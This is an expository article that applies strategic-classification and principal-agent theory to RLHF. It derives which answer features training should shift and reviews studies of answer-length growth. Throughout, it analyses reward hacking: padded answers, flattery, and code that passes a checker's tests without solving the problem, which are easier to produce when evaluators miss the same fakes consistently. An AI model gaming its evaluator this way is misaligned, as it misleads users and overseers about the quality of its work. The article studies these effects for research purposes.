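# Do language models game their evaluators the way strategic classification predicts?

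## Strategic classification and training on human feedback

Strategic classification is a branch of machine learning theory that studies scoring rules when people can change what a rule measures to get a better score, though doing so takes effort or money. For example, loan applicants can learn how banks score them and adapt, as can university candidates and the owners of websites ranked by search engines. Researchers use the theory to predict which changes people will make and to design rules that account for them. The theory formalises Goodhart's law, an older idea from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

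After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further on judgements of its answers, made by people or by software that stands in for them. These models tend to write long answers, format them heavily, and agree with the user, and they sometimes produce code that passes the checker's tests without solving the problem. These habits resemble the behaviour of an applicant trying to raise their score. Whether strategic classification predicts them depends on what the theory assumes about its agents and on which parts of a training run could fill the agents' roles.

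### A lender and its applicants

Suppose a lender sees in its records that borrowers with four or more credit accounts repay their loans and that borrowers with fewer do not. It announces that it will approve anyone with at least four. Accounts are easy to open, so applicants who know the rule open the ones they lack, but this doesn't make them any more able to repay. The lender approves more applicants, and some of the new borrowers default.

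Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, turned situations of this kind into a game with two moves. Their own example is a school that admits pupils partly on the number of books in the parents' home, which correlates strongly with success at school; parents can respond by filling an attic with books that nobody reads. One player in the game is the evaluator, whom they call Jury. The other is the agent, whom they call Contestant. The game has these parts:

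- x, the agent's features at the start (here, how many accounts the applicant has);
- h(x), the truth that the evaluator cares about, which is +1 if the applicant would repay and −1 if not;
- f, the rule that the evaluator publishes, which gives +1 for approval and −1 for rejection;
- z, any set of features that the agent could present instead of x;
- c(x, z), what it costs the agent to get from x to z.

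The evaluator moves first and publishes f. The agent then moves from x to

Δ(x) = the z that maximises f(z) − c(x, z).

The agent chooses the z that maximizes the verdict f(z) minus the cost of moving there. Since f takes only the values +1 and −1, going from rejection to approval is worth 2. An agent whom the rule would reject therefore moves to the lowest-cost z that the rule accepts if that cost is below 2, and otherwise stays put. An agent whom the rule already accepts has no reason to move.

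Suppose each new account costs 0.6 on this scale. If the bar is four accounts, an applicant who has one opens three more, at a cost of 1.8, and gets the loan. An applicant with none would need four, at a cost of 2.4, and doesn't open any. The lender therefore approves everyone who started with one, two or three accounts, all of whom it wanted to reject. If it foresees this, it can raise the bar to seven. An applicant with three accounts would then need four more, at a cost of 2.4, and doesn't open them, while an applicant with four opens three more, at a cost of 1.8. The lender now makes every decision correctly, but good borrowers have to open accounts whose only purpose is to distinguish them from bad borrowers.

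Hardt and colleagues show that this kind of correction works well beyond the toy case. They call a cost function separable if the cost of a move is an amount that depends only on the new state minus an amount that depends only on the old one, or zero if the difference is negative. For such functions, the evaluator's best rule is a threshold on the first amount, calculated for the state the agent presents, and their algorithm finds a nearly optimal threshold from labelled examples. With general cost functions, the problem is computationally intractable (NP-hard), even if the costs behave like ordinary distances. They also tested the method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. With simulated gaming and a cost function that was only roughly right, it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming.

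The formula rests on strong assumptions. The evaluator commits to a rule and does not change it after seeing the response. The agent knows the rule, bears the cost of every change, and finds the best response without error. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025), a survey of the field, calls full knowledge of the rule a useful worst case that is far from the truth in practice, since people adapt to rules they only partly understand. Later models allow agents who hold mistaken beliefs about the rule, respond to a noisy version of it, or make any available change that fools the classifier. No single model of partial knowledge has become standard.

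Podimata also distinguishes two kinds of reward for the agent. In the first, the agent cares only about clearing a threshold, as the loan applicant does. In the second, the agent's payoff is the score f(z) itself, which can take any value, and a higher score is always better. An agent of the second kind has no threshold to stop at, so it keeps changing its features until a further increase in score is not worth the effort.

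Most rules use several features, so the agent also has to choose which one to change. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) proves that if each feature takes a fixed amount of effort per unit to change and the rule adds features up with fixed weights, an agent who responds changes only the feature that raises the score most per unit of effort. For example, a lender may give income six times the weight of credit accounts, but if income is twenty times as hard to raise, applicants will still open accounts.

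### Gaming and improvement

In the lender's game, Hardt and colleagues define the evaluator's payoff by comparing the verdict on an applicant's new features with the truth about the old ones, so every change the applicant makes counts as deception. Real applicants can also improve. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) contrasts two ways to look like a better borrower. Shifting spending between credit cards affects only the score, while taking a money-management course can make the applicant more likely to repay.

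Gaming means raising the score without improving the quality the evaluator wants to measure, while improvement means raising the score by raising that quality. In the linear model of Ahmadi and colleagues, each feature is either an improvement feature or a gaming feature. After the agent changes its features, its true quality depends on the new values of the improvement features and the old values of the gaming features, but the evaluator sees only the new values of both. If the feature with the most weight relative to the effort of changing it is an improvement feature, the evaluator can publish the true standard and let agents work towards it. The difficulty arises when that feature is a gaming feature.

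*PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) uses a threshold to show that the two kinds of response call for different rules. Suppose borrowers with a credit score of 600 or more are good customers, and anyone can raise their score by up to 20 points through real effort, such as paying off expensive debt. The lender does not know the 600 figure exactly and has to estimate it from data. Any bar between 600 and 620 makes no errors, because everyone who clears it is a good customer by then, and every good customer can clear it. A slightly strict rule does no harm here because the people just below it respond by improving. If people could instead gain the 20 points without becoming better customers, a bar at 600 would let in everyone with a score of 580 or more.

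An honest change can also raise a score while lowering the quality it is meant to measure. Attias and colleagues give the example of an athlete who is scored on strength when endurance is what matters. Strength training really does change the athlete, but it may reduce their endurance.

Whether people manipulate or improve depends partly on how much harder improvement is. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models agents who can do either, where improvement is harder but also works better. Agents improve if the extra difficulty is modest, but if it is large enough, every agent who responds at all manipulates. An evaluator who wants honest effort can therefore try to make manipulation harder or improvement easier, or change what the rule rewards.

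### The student who can study or cheat

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a rule can make honest effort the agent's best choice. Their agent has a fixed budget of effort, B, and divides it among several activities. The evaluator cannot observe the activities, only the features that they produce. Write eⱼ for the effort that goes into activity j, and αⱼᵢ for how strongly that activity feeds feature i. The value of the feature is then

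Fᵢ = gᵢ(Σⱼ αⱼᵢ eⱼ),

where the sum runs over all activities and gᵢ is an increasing function with constant or diminishing returns. The evaluator chooses a rule that turns the features into a score, and the agent spends the budget in whatever way makes the score highest.

Their worked example is a student graded on a test and homework. Studying raises both marks. Cheating raises only the test mark, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework mark. The teacher wants the student to study, but controls only how much each mark counts towards the final grade.

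Consider an hour of study. The student could get the same test mark from some amount of cheating and the same homework mark from some amount of copying. If those two amounts together come to less than an hour, the student can drop the studying, match both marks and have time left over to push them higher. No choice of weights will then make studying the best plan. The teacher can succeed only if

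(test marks per hour of study ÷ test marks per hour of cheating) + (homework marks per hour of study ÷ homework marks per hour of copying) ≥ 1.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the condition is also sufficient. Whenever it holds, some weighting makes the student put all of the effort into studying. Suppose an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 marks to its piece of work and an hour of study adds 2 marks to each. Cheating or copying raises either mark faster than studying does, but the sum is 2/3 + 2/3, which is more than 1, so the condition holds. If marks grow in proportion to effort and both pieces count equally, an hour of study is worth 4 marks and an hour of cheating or copying is worth 3, so the student studies. If the teacher counts only the test, study is worth 2 and cheating 3, so the student cheats. If an hour of study added only 1 mark to each piece, the sum would be 2/3, and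 the teacher would have to change the assignments because no weighting would make the student study.

The general theorem extends this to any number of activities and features. If any rule that never lowers the score when a feature rises can induce a given division of effort, then a weighted sum of the features can too. Whether the evaluator can succeed depends only on the rates αⱼᵢ at which one activity can replace another, though the right weights also depend on the size of the budget and the shape of the functions gᵢ. The result assumes that the evaluator knows the rates. In this model, honest work is protected because it raises several features together, while each form of cheating raises only one. Kleinberg and Raghavan apply the same idea to a restaurant on a review site. The owner can buy good reviews or pay people to check in, but better food brings in both reviews and visitors, so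 a ranking that balances the two gives the owner more reason to cook well.

The claim that an activity improves the agent is causal, as Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) make explicit in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*. Suppose an employer scores software engineers on their contributions to open-source projects. Rewarding contributions produces better engineers if contributing makes people more skilled, but it adds no skill if skilled people merely tend to contribute more. Past data can look identical in both cases. Miller and colleagues class a rule as encouraging improvement if average true quality rises once everyone has responded to it, and as encouraging gaming otherwise. A rule that scores only a symptom of quality can still produce improvement if people find it easier to change the symptom and its cause together than to fake the symptom alone. Miller and colleagues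 also prove that anyone with a reliable method for finding rules that encourage improvement could use it to work out which variables cause which. Such a method must therefore contain causal knowledge, whether or not its designer sees it that way. An evaluator can acquire that knowledge by experiment, but generally not from observational data alone.

### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

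Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people rate highly. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) calls it the main way to align language models with human preferences and divides it into three stages.

The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on examples of good answers until it follows instructions reasonably well. The resulting model usually serves later as the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions. Here it is the language model, which, given a prompt q, assigns each possible answer y a probability π(y | q).

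In the second stage the developers build the reward model. They take a prompt, draw two answers to it from the fine-tuned model, and ask an annotator which is better. The annotator may be a person or another language model. After collecting many such comparisons they train a separate model, r, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The training follows the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, which ties the numbers to the choices:

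probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give each answer an even chance of winning. If A leads by one point, it should win about 73 per cent of the time, and if it leads by three points, about 95 per cent. Only the differences between scores matter under this formula, not their absolute level. Training adjusts r to make the comparisons in the data as probable as possible. Developers would like to maximise the real value of an answer to people, but they have no direct access to it, as *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, so they use the reward model as a proxy.

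The third stage is the reinforcement learning. The policy produces answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy so that answers with high scores become more probable and answers with low scores less so. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is one widely used algorithm for this and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is another. Whatever the algorithm, the usual objective is to make

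average of r(q, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

as large as possible over the prompts in the training set. The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. In the second, π_ref is the reference policy, and KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a statistical measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. To compute it, one draws answers from the policy in training and averages log π(y | q) − log π_ref(y | q). If the policy has made an answer twice as probable as the reference policy did, that answer contributes log 2, or about 0.69. The number β sets the price: at β = 0.1, doubling the probability of an answer costs it about 0.07 points of reward. In practice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the score usually arrives once, at the end of the answer, while the algorithm spreads the penalty over the individual tokens, the word fragments of which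 the answer consists.

Developers add the penalty because the reward model's scores are sometimes wrong. The reward model was trained on comparisons between answers from the fine-tuned model, so its scores are most reliable for similar answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the penalty as a way to keep the policy close to the reward model's training data. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards answers that score well only because the reward model scores them incorrectly. The penalty also helps preserve the policy's existing fluency.

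### Who plays which part

Set beside the lender's game, the parts of RLHF line up as follows.

| Role in the theory | The lender | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | The lender | The annotators, and the reward model that imitates them |
| Published rule, f | At least four accounts | The reward model's score |
| Agent | The applicant | The policy |
| Features at the start, x | Accounts before the announcement | Properties of the reference policy's answers |
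| Features after the response, z | Accounts at the time of application | Properties of the trained policy's answers |
| Cost of change, c | Time and fees for new accounts | Distance from the reference policy, with β as its price |
| True quality, h | Whether the applicant repays | How good the answer really is |

"Features" is the term that carries over most loosely. A loan form lists its features, whereas a reward model takes in raw text with no instruction to look at length or tone. Theorists still often describe the reward as a weighted sum of features of the prompt and the answer, as *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) does. This description is useful if the features are taken to be properties an observer can measure, such as an answer's length, number of bullet points, confidence of tone, and correctness. Only some of these are part of what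 makes an answer good, so the distinction between gaming and improvement applies to RLHF too. Kleinberg and Raghavan's hidden effort also has a counterpart, because the reward model receives only the finished answer, not whether the policy reached it by solving the problem or by imitating the look of a solution.

In other respects, strategic classification fits training on human feedback more closely than one might expect. In the formal version of Hardt and colleagues' game, Contestant chooses a single function that sets where every applicant in the population should move, rather than responding for one applicant at a time. A policy is likewise a single object that has to answer every prompt. The policy's payoff is also the score itself, rather than clearing a threshold, so it corresponds to the second of Podimata's two kinds of agent, which always benefits from a higher score.

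The assumption that the agent knows the rule fits language models less well. A loan applicant reads the rule and reasons about it, but the policy has no access to the reward model's formula. It produces answers, and the training algorithm adjusts its probabilities according to their scores. Over many thousands of answers, this can produce much the same behavior as a deliberate best response, though some would hesitate to call the policy an agent.

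In some variants, the evaluator takes another form. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, so the rule is implicit in the annotators' choices. For mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic checker that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs a set of tests.

As in the lender's game, the evaluator commits to a rule first and the policy then responds. In the standard pipeline, developers finish the reward model before reinforcement learning begins and freeze it for the whole run, so the rule does not change as the policy adapts to it. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) notes that developers often repeat these two steps in rounds, training a new reward model each time and using the latest policy as the new reference. The evaluator can therefore revise its rule between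 rounds, much as a lender can revise its criteria after a bad year, but the rule stays fixed within each round.

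## What the theory predicts for a trained language model

In the lender's game, applicants change whatever is easiest to change. Applying the theory to a language model therefore requires a measure of how hard each change is for the model to make. The KL penalty provides one, because simple algebra converts it into a penalty for each answer.

### The price of an answer

Take a single prompt q. The KL term is the average of log π(y | q) − log π_ref(y | q) over the policy's answers, and separating the two logarithms turns the training objective into

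average of [r(q, y) − β × (−log π_ref(y | q))] + β × H(π).

Here H(π) is the entropy of the policy, which is the average of −log π(y | q). It is higher when the policy spreads its probability over many answers than when it keeps giving the same few.

The expression in square brackets has the same form as the loan applicant's payoff, f(z) − c(x, z). The reward is the score, and the cost of an answer is β times −log π_ref(y | q). This cost grows as the answer becomes less likely under the reference policy, whether or not the answer is good. With β = 0.5, an answer that the reference policy gives one time in five has a cost of 0.80, and an answer that it gives one time in 500 has a cost of 3.11.

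The cost of replacing one answer with another is the new answer's penalty minus the old one's. This is almost the separable cost for which Hardt and colleagues found the evaluator's best rule, but their cost never falls below zero. Here the cost is negative when a policy moves to a more familiar answer, because its penalty decreases.

The entropy term has no counterpart in the lender's game. Without it, the best policy would always give the one answer with the highest reward after costs. With it, the best policy spreads its answers out, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the exact solution:

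π*(y | q) = π_ref(y | q) × e^(r(q, y)/β) ÷ Z(q),

where Z(q) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, ideal training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends only on its score and on β, and then rescales.

If the penalty is weak enough, training can make a higher-scoring answer overtake one that was more probable at the start. Suppose the reference policy gives answer A one time in five and answer B one time in 500, and the reward model scores A at 1.0 and B at 1.5. Before training, A is 100 times as probable as B. After ideal training with β = 0.5, A is still 37 times as probable. With β = 0.1, B is about one and a half times as probable as A.

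Real training may stop well short of this solution. Algorithms such as PPO learn from answers the policy produces, and at first it produces B only once in 500 attempts. A rare answer is therefore hard to find as well as hard to adopt.

If the reward depends only on length, summing the solution over all answers of the same length gives a result of the same form. The trained probability of a length is the reference policy's total probability for that length, times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The penalty for departing from the reference policy to produce a given length therefore depends on how often that policy writes answers that long, not on the probability of any one of them. Any particular 800-word answer has a minuscule probability because each additional token multiplies in another factor below 1, but there are vastly more possible 800-word answers than 80-word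 ones, so long answers as a group need not be rare.

### How far each feature moves

Now suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of several features, with weight gᵢ on feature i. Suppose also that the reference policy's answers vary independently on each feature, following a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σᵢ. Multiplying a bell curve by e^(gᵢ × feature ÷ β) gives another bell curve of the same width, with its mean shifted by

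dᵢ = gᵢσᵢ²/β.

The same result follows from treating the penalty as a cost. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) shows, for a problem in robot control, that the KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same covariance is a squared shift of the mean, scaled by that covariance. For independent features it comes to the sum of dᵢ²/(2σᵢ²), so the policy in effect chooses its shifts to maximise

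the sum over features of gᵢdᵢ − βdᵢ²/(2σᵢ²).

This is a quadratic manipulation cost. The marginal cost of changing a feature starts near zero and rises as the change grows, so the policy stops where the marginal cost equals the marginal gain. An agent facing this cost changes every feature with nonzero weight, and makes the largest changes where weight times σᵢ² is largest. In the linear model described earlier, where every unit of change has the same cost, an agent changes only its single best feature.

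The numbers below are invented to illustrate the formula, with β = 0.5 and both features measured on a common scale.

| Feature | Reward weight, g | Spread under the reference policy, σ | Shift, gσ²/β | Reward gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Length | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

The reward model gives correctness more than three times the weight of length, yet length moves 7.5 times as far because the reference policy's answers vary widely in length but little in correctness. Ease of change depends on σ², so having five times the spread makes length 25 times as easy to move. Correctness would need a weight of 7.5 to move as far as length does.

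The size of a shift depends on the units used to measure the feature, so comparing shifts means little without a common scale. The reward gained does not depend on those units, and length supplies 0.18 of the total gain of 0.26, or about 69 per cent. Halving β would double both shifts and leave their ratio unchanged.

Correctness still rises in this example. With independent features and a fixed β, the formula implies that length will account for most of the change, not that answers will get worse. Features compete if developers fix the total distance from the reference policy instead of β. The two shifts in the table add up to a KL divergence of 0.26, of which length accounts for 0.18. If the reward model ignored length and training ran to the same total distance, correctness would rise by 0.14 instead of 0.08.

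The assumption of a bell curve is unnecessary for small changes, because a feature's mean begins to move at a rate equal to its variance as g/β rises from zero, whatever the distribution. The assumption of a weighted sum has some basis in how reward models work. Liu and colleagues describe how a reward model typically computes its score as a weighted sum of the numbers in a language model's internal representation of the prompt and answer (4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA). But length and correctness are not among those numbers, so a single weight on either is only an approximation.

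### Teachers and test scores

Economists reached a similar formula long before RLHF. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employee whose job has several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. Its leading example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to write and speak well. The paper also mentions a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 passed students the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

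In their model, the employee chooses how much effort to put into each task, bears a cost that depends on all the efforts, and earns a fixed wage plus a commission on each measured result. The employee raises the effort on a task until one more unit costs as much as it pays. If the tasks don't affect each other's costs, a small increase in a task's commission raises the effort on it by 1/C″ per unit of commission, where C″ is how quickly the cost of another unit of effort rises. In the Gaussian case above, C″ is β/σᵢ², so 1/C″ is σᵢ²/β. The two formulas are the same, with the reward weight in place of the commission, so ease of change was part of the economic theory from the beginning.

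Much of Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis concerns tasks that compete for the same limited attention. Suppose a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. If the builder can move attention freely between the two, any bonus for punctuality draws all of it away from detail. The best contract then pays a flat fee, provided the builder will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Weaker incentives can thus be better than stronger ones when the evaluator measures only part of what matters. In RLHF, a larger β similarly weakens the incentive by keeping the policy closer to how it would behave without the reward.

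### Four predictions

The derivation gives four claims about trained language models that evidence could contradict.

**Concentration.** Training should move each feature in proportion to its reward weight times its ease of change. If two features carry equal weight, the one that varied more under the reference policy should move further. The prediction fails if the shifts follow the reward weights alone, or if features that hardly varied before training move as much as equally rewarded features that varied widely. Confirming it would not show that the movement is gaming, because even under an ideal evaluator the policy should make easy improvements before hard ones.

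Gaming should shrink when real improvement becomes possible and the evaluator can see it. This prediction extends a common assumption in strategic classification. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026), for example, describes agents as typically turning to dishonest actions when these are easier than genuine effort.

Suppose a checker gives 1 point to any program that passes its tests and 0 to the rest. The reference policy solves the problem in 1 per cent of its attempts, and in another 2 per cent it writes a fake, which passes without solving the problem. Training that reaches the exact solution multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so two-thirds of the passing programs are fakes, whatever the value of β. If the reference policy solved an easier problem 18 per cent of the time and still wrote fakes 2 per cent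 of the time, only a tenth of the passing programs would be fakes. The share also depends on what the checker can detect. If it could recognise real solutions to the harder problem and give them an extra 0.2 points, then at β = 0.1 the share of fakes would fall from two-thirds to about a fifth.

*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) applies Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of the student to language models and separates the same two conditions. As in the original, the designer can reward only coarse features of an answer, so some outputs can't be obtained with any reward that never falls when a feature rises. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan add that each model has a limited range of possible outputs. One model might be unable to avoid invented facts without getting worse in some other respect. A larger computing budget lets the model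 produce more of everything, but doesn't change which mixtures of qualities a reward can produce. They consider rewards that a designer conveys through a prompt, not through training, so their work supports the logic of the prediction more than its application to RLHF.

The prediction fails if a policy games just as often on tasks it can solve as on otherwise similar tasks it cannot, even though the evaluator can tell real solutions from fakes.

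When the scoring rule changes, the model's behaviour should change too. If developers remove the reward for length and retrain from the original reference policy, answers should return to their original length. If they penalise length instead, answers should become shorter than that. Other features that tend to vary with length should also change. The prediction fails if the old behaviour persists after such retraining or if the related features stay the same.

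The starting point of the retraining matters. If developers train in rounds, and the latest policy becomes the reference and already writes long answers, then long answers no longer depart from the reference. The theory then implies that they will persist even after the reward for length is removed. Their persistence counts against the prediction only if the reference policy has stayed the same.

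**Weak evaluator.** Gaming should be most common where the evaluator is easiest to fool. In the harder version of the programming example, suppose the checker has an even chance of catching each fake. A fake then earns half a point on average, and at β = 0.1 fakes fall from two-thirds to about 1 per cent of all real solutions and attempted fakes combined. But if the checker always catches one half of the possible fakes and never catches the other half, the policy can use the ones that are never caught, and half of its passing programs are still fakes. An evaluator that consistently misses the same fakes is therefore much easier to exploit than one that misses fakes at random at the same rate. The prediction fails if gaming is equally common under strong and weak evaluators when the policy and the tasks are the same.

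The rule-change and weak-evaluator predictions are the least distinctive of the four. Almost any theory in which training optimizes for the score would also make them, so a failure would be more informative than a success. The concentration prediction is the most direct test of strategic classification because it depends on the cost of change.

### How to measure cost without circular reasoning

To test the concentration prediction, researchers have to measure how hard each feature is to change before training, or at least without looking at what training changed. Otherwise the reasoning is circular. For example, if a researcher concludes that length was easy to change because answers grew longer during training, that conclusion can't also explain why they grew longer. Any feature that changed would count as easy to change and all others as hard, so no result could contradict the theory.

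One way is to draw many answers to each prompt from the reference policy and calculate each feature's variance among them. The comparison has to be between answers to the same prompt, because the fact that a model writes long essays and short translations doesn't necessarily mean it could easily write a longer translation.

Another measure is the number of samples it takes to find a better answer. If the reference policy solves a problem in one attempt out of 50, it takes 50 attempts on average to find a correct answer. Making the policy always answer correctly, with its behaviour otherwise unchanged, requires a KL divergence of log 50, or about 3.9. About half of the answers to a prompt are longer than the median, so making the policy always write one of these requires only log 2, or about 0.7. This measure is especially useful when β is close to zero, because the penalty for moving away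 from the reference policy is then almost zero and the main remaining obstacle is finding a good answer.

The reward weights also need to be measured independently. For example, a researcher can lengthen an answer without adding substance and see how much its score rises. With both quantities measured, the researcher can predict which features will change most, then train the model to test the prediction. The equivalent precaution for the weak-evaluator prediction is to measure the evaluator's error rate on a fixed set of answers that the policy in training did not write.

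### A distortion index

AI researchers usually call gaming a training signal "reward hacking". In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to it and offer a way to predict which behaviours a given reward model will distort. They assume that the quality of an answer has many dimensions, that the evaluator covers only some of them, and that the language model behaves as if it divided a fixed budget of effort among them all. They also assume that more effort on a dimension always raises its quality, but with diminishing returns.

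The model's behaviour responds partly to the evaluator and partly to what the designer really wants. Wang and Huang write λ, a number between 0 and 1, for the evaluator's share of the influence. The effective weight of a dimension is then

- λ × the evaluator's weight + (1 − λ) × the true weight, if the evaluator covers the dimension;
- (1 − λ) × the true weight, if it does not.

Wang and Huang's distortion index is the effective weight divided by the true weight. They claim that a dimension the evaluator covers gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1, and that dimensions with a higher index get more effort. Every dimension the evaluator misses has an index of 1 − λ, the lowest possible value. Developers could calculate the index before releasing a model. They can find the evaluator's weights by testing how the reward model's score responds to small changes,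 and estimate the true weights by asking experts. If human raters find it hard to tell a pleasing mistake from an unwelcome truth, the reward model will give too much weight to user satisfaction, and Wang and Huang predict that the trained model will flatter its users.

The main theorem holds up, so dimensions that the evaluator misses get less effort than they would in the ideal allocation. The ranking is weaker because it assumes that effort produces quality at the same rate in every dimension. Wang and Huang say that formatting, for example, takes little effort to improve and factual accuracy takes a lot, but the assumption removes that difference. They concede that the ranking may change without the assumption and suggest checking this for each system. The ranking also requires equal true weights, because effort depends on the effective weight, not its ratio to the true weight.

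The model can be extended to include how easy each dimension is to improve. Suppose that the quality of a dimension is a constant a times the square root of the effort spent on it, with a larger a for easier dimensions. The best allocation then makes the quality of each dimension proportional to its effective weight times a². This matches the Gaussian result, with a² in place of σ². The concentration prediction therefore fits naturally into Wang and Huang's framework, but their ranking leaves out the part about ease of improvement.

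The claim that an index below 1 means too little effort is wrong even when all dimensions are equally easy. Take two dimensions, each with a true weight of 1, and let quality be the square root of effort in both. Set λ at 0.5. The evaluator gives the first dimension a weight of 0.5 and ignores the second. The effective weights are

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 for the first dimension, and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the second.

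Since the true weights are both 1, the effective weights of 0.75 and 0.5 are also the distortion indices. With square-root returns, effort is proportional to the square of the effective weight, so the first dimension gets 0.5625/(0.5625 + 0.25), or about 69 per cent of the effort. This is more than its ideal share of 50 per cent, even though its index is well below 1.

Comparing the index with 1 is a mistake because the budget is fixed, so the effort a dimension gets depends on how its index compares with the others. Here, the second dimension has lost even more weight than the first. Likewise, a dimension with an index above 1 may not get too much effort if another dimension's index is much higher. Developers who used the index as Wang and Huang propose could therefore strengthen the reward for a dimension that already gets too much effort.

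Wang and Huang also argue that evaluation becomes less complete as models gain tools, such as web search or code execution. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and each pair of interacting tools adds another. If every pair interacts, 5 tools add at least 15 dimensions and 20 tools add at least 210. An evaluator with two checks per tool would cover at most two-thirds of the dimensions with 5 tools and less than a fifth with 20. Together with the weak-evaluator prediction, this suggests that models with many tools will game more. Wang and Huang propose giving the same model different numbers of tools and measuring its quality on dimensions the evaluator ignores, but they leave this and other experiments to future work.

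### The proxy compression hypothesis

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from Fudan University, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose a broader explanation, the proxy compression hypothesis. People care about many qualities of an answer, including its truth, tone and safety. A reward model compresses these into one score, so answers of very different quality, such as a valid proof and an invented argument, can receive the same score. Training then pushes the policy hard towards high scores, including those the evaluator awards by mistake. When developers update the evaluator in response, the policy adapts again, and the two can end up with the same blind spots.

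The survey relies at several points on differences in how hard it is to raise a score. Wang and colleagues write that high scores in the evaluator's blind spots are "computationally cheaper" to obtain, that surface features such as length and deferential formatting are easier to produce than better reasoning, and that wordiness is an easy way to get a high score. These claims are plausible and close to the concentration prediction, but the survey doesn't report a measurement of difficulty for any of them. It cites studies of what happened during training, such as work by Singhal and colleagues in which answers grew longer as training went on. Such studies show that a feature changed and that the reward model gave it higher scores, but showing that it was easier to change than correctness would take the kind of measurement described above.

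The survey also uses "cheap" in more than one sense. In its discussion of invented reasoning, it suggests that when honest and fabricated reasoning both lead to the right answer, training will favour whichever takes less computation or earns reward more reliably. Reliability matters because the policy is trained to maximise average reward. Computation, however, does not appear in the standard RLHF objective, whose only penalty is for distance from the reference policy. If two kinds of answer always receive the same score, ideal training leaves the ratio between them unchanged, however much computation each takes.

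Wang and colleagues also argue that a policy can exploit a feature that was originally rare, such as a flattering tone, while adding very little to the KL penalty. The derivation above implies the opposite. If the reference policy flatters the user in one answer out of 100, a policy that always does so has a KL divergence of at least log 100, or about 4.6. That is more than the policy would need to always solve the problem it originally solved one time in 50. Flattery adds little to the penalty only if the reference policy already flattered fairly often, which researchers can check by sampling from it before training.

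## Longer answers and heavier formatting

Changes in length and formatting are the best documented effects of training a language model on human feedback, so they are a natural first test of the concentration prediction. The test requires measuring how much each feature raises the score, how widely it varied under the reference policy, and how far it moved in training. Most studies report the movement, and many measure the effect on the score, but very few measure the earlier variation.

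### Three training runs

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues used PPO to train language models with 7 billion parameters in three settings. WebGPT contains questions that call for a long written answer, with human annotators choosing between pairs of answers. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as better. RLCD contains conversations with synthetic preferences, where a language model wrote both answers, one of them under an instruction to be, for example, unhelpful.

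| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Longest of eight answers before PPO (tokens) | 141 | 249 | 117 |
| Share of the reward gain at fixed length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Training pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |

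Answers got longer in all three settings, and their rewards rose. To find out how much of the extra reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each bin before and after training. Answers in the same bin are nearly the same length, so length can explain little of any gain within a bin. They averaged these gains, weighting bins by their number of answers, and divided the result by the total gain to estimate the share that didn't come from length. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall, but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length.

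The WebGPT figure is unreliable because few answers from before and after training fell into the same length bins. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the runs with three times the KL penalty, which kept the WebGPT answers to an average of 120 tokens. In these runs, 15 per cent of the gain on WebGPT, 57 per cent on Stack and 19 per cent on RLCD occurred at fixed length. Longer answers still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

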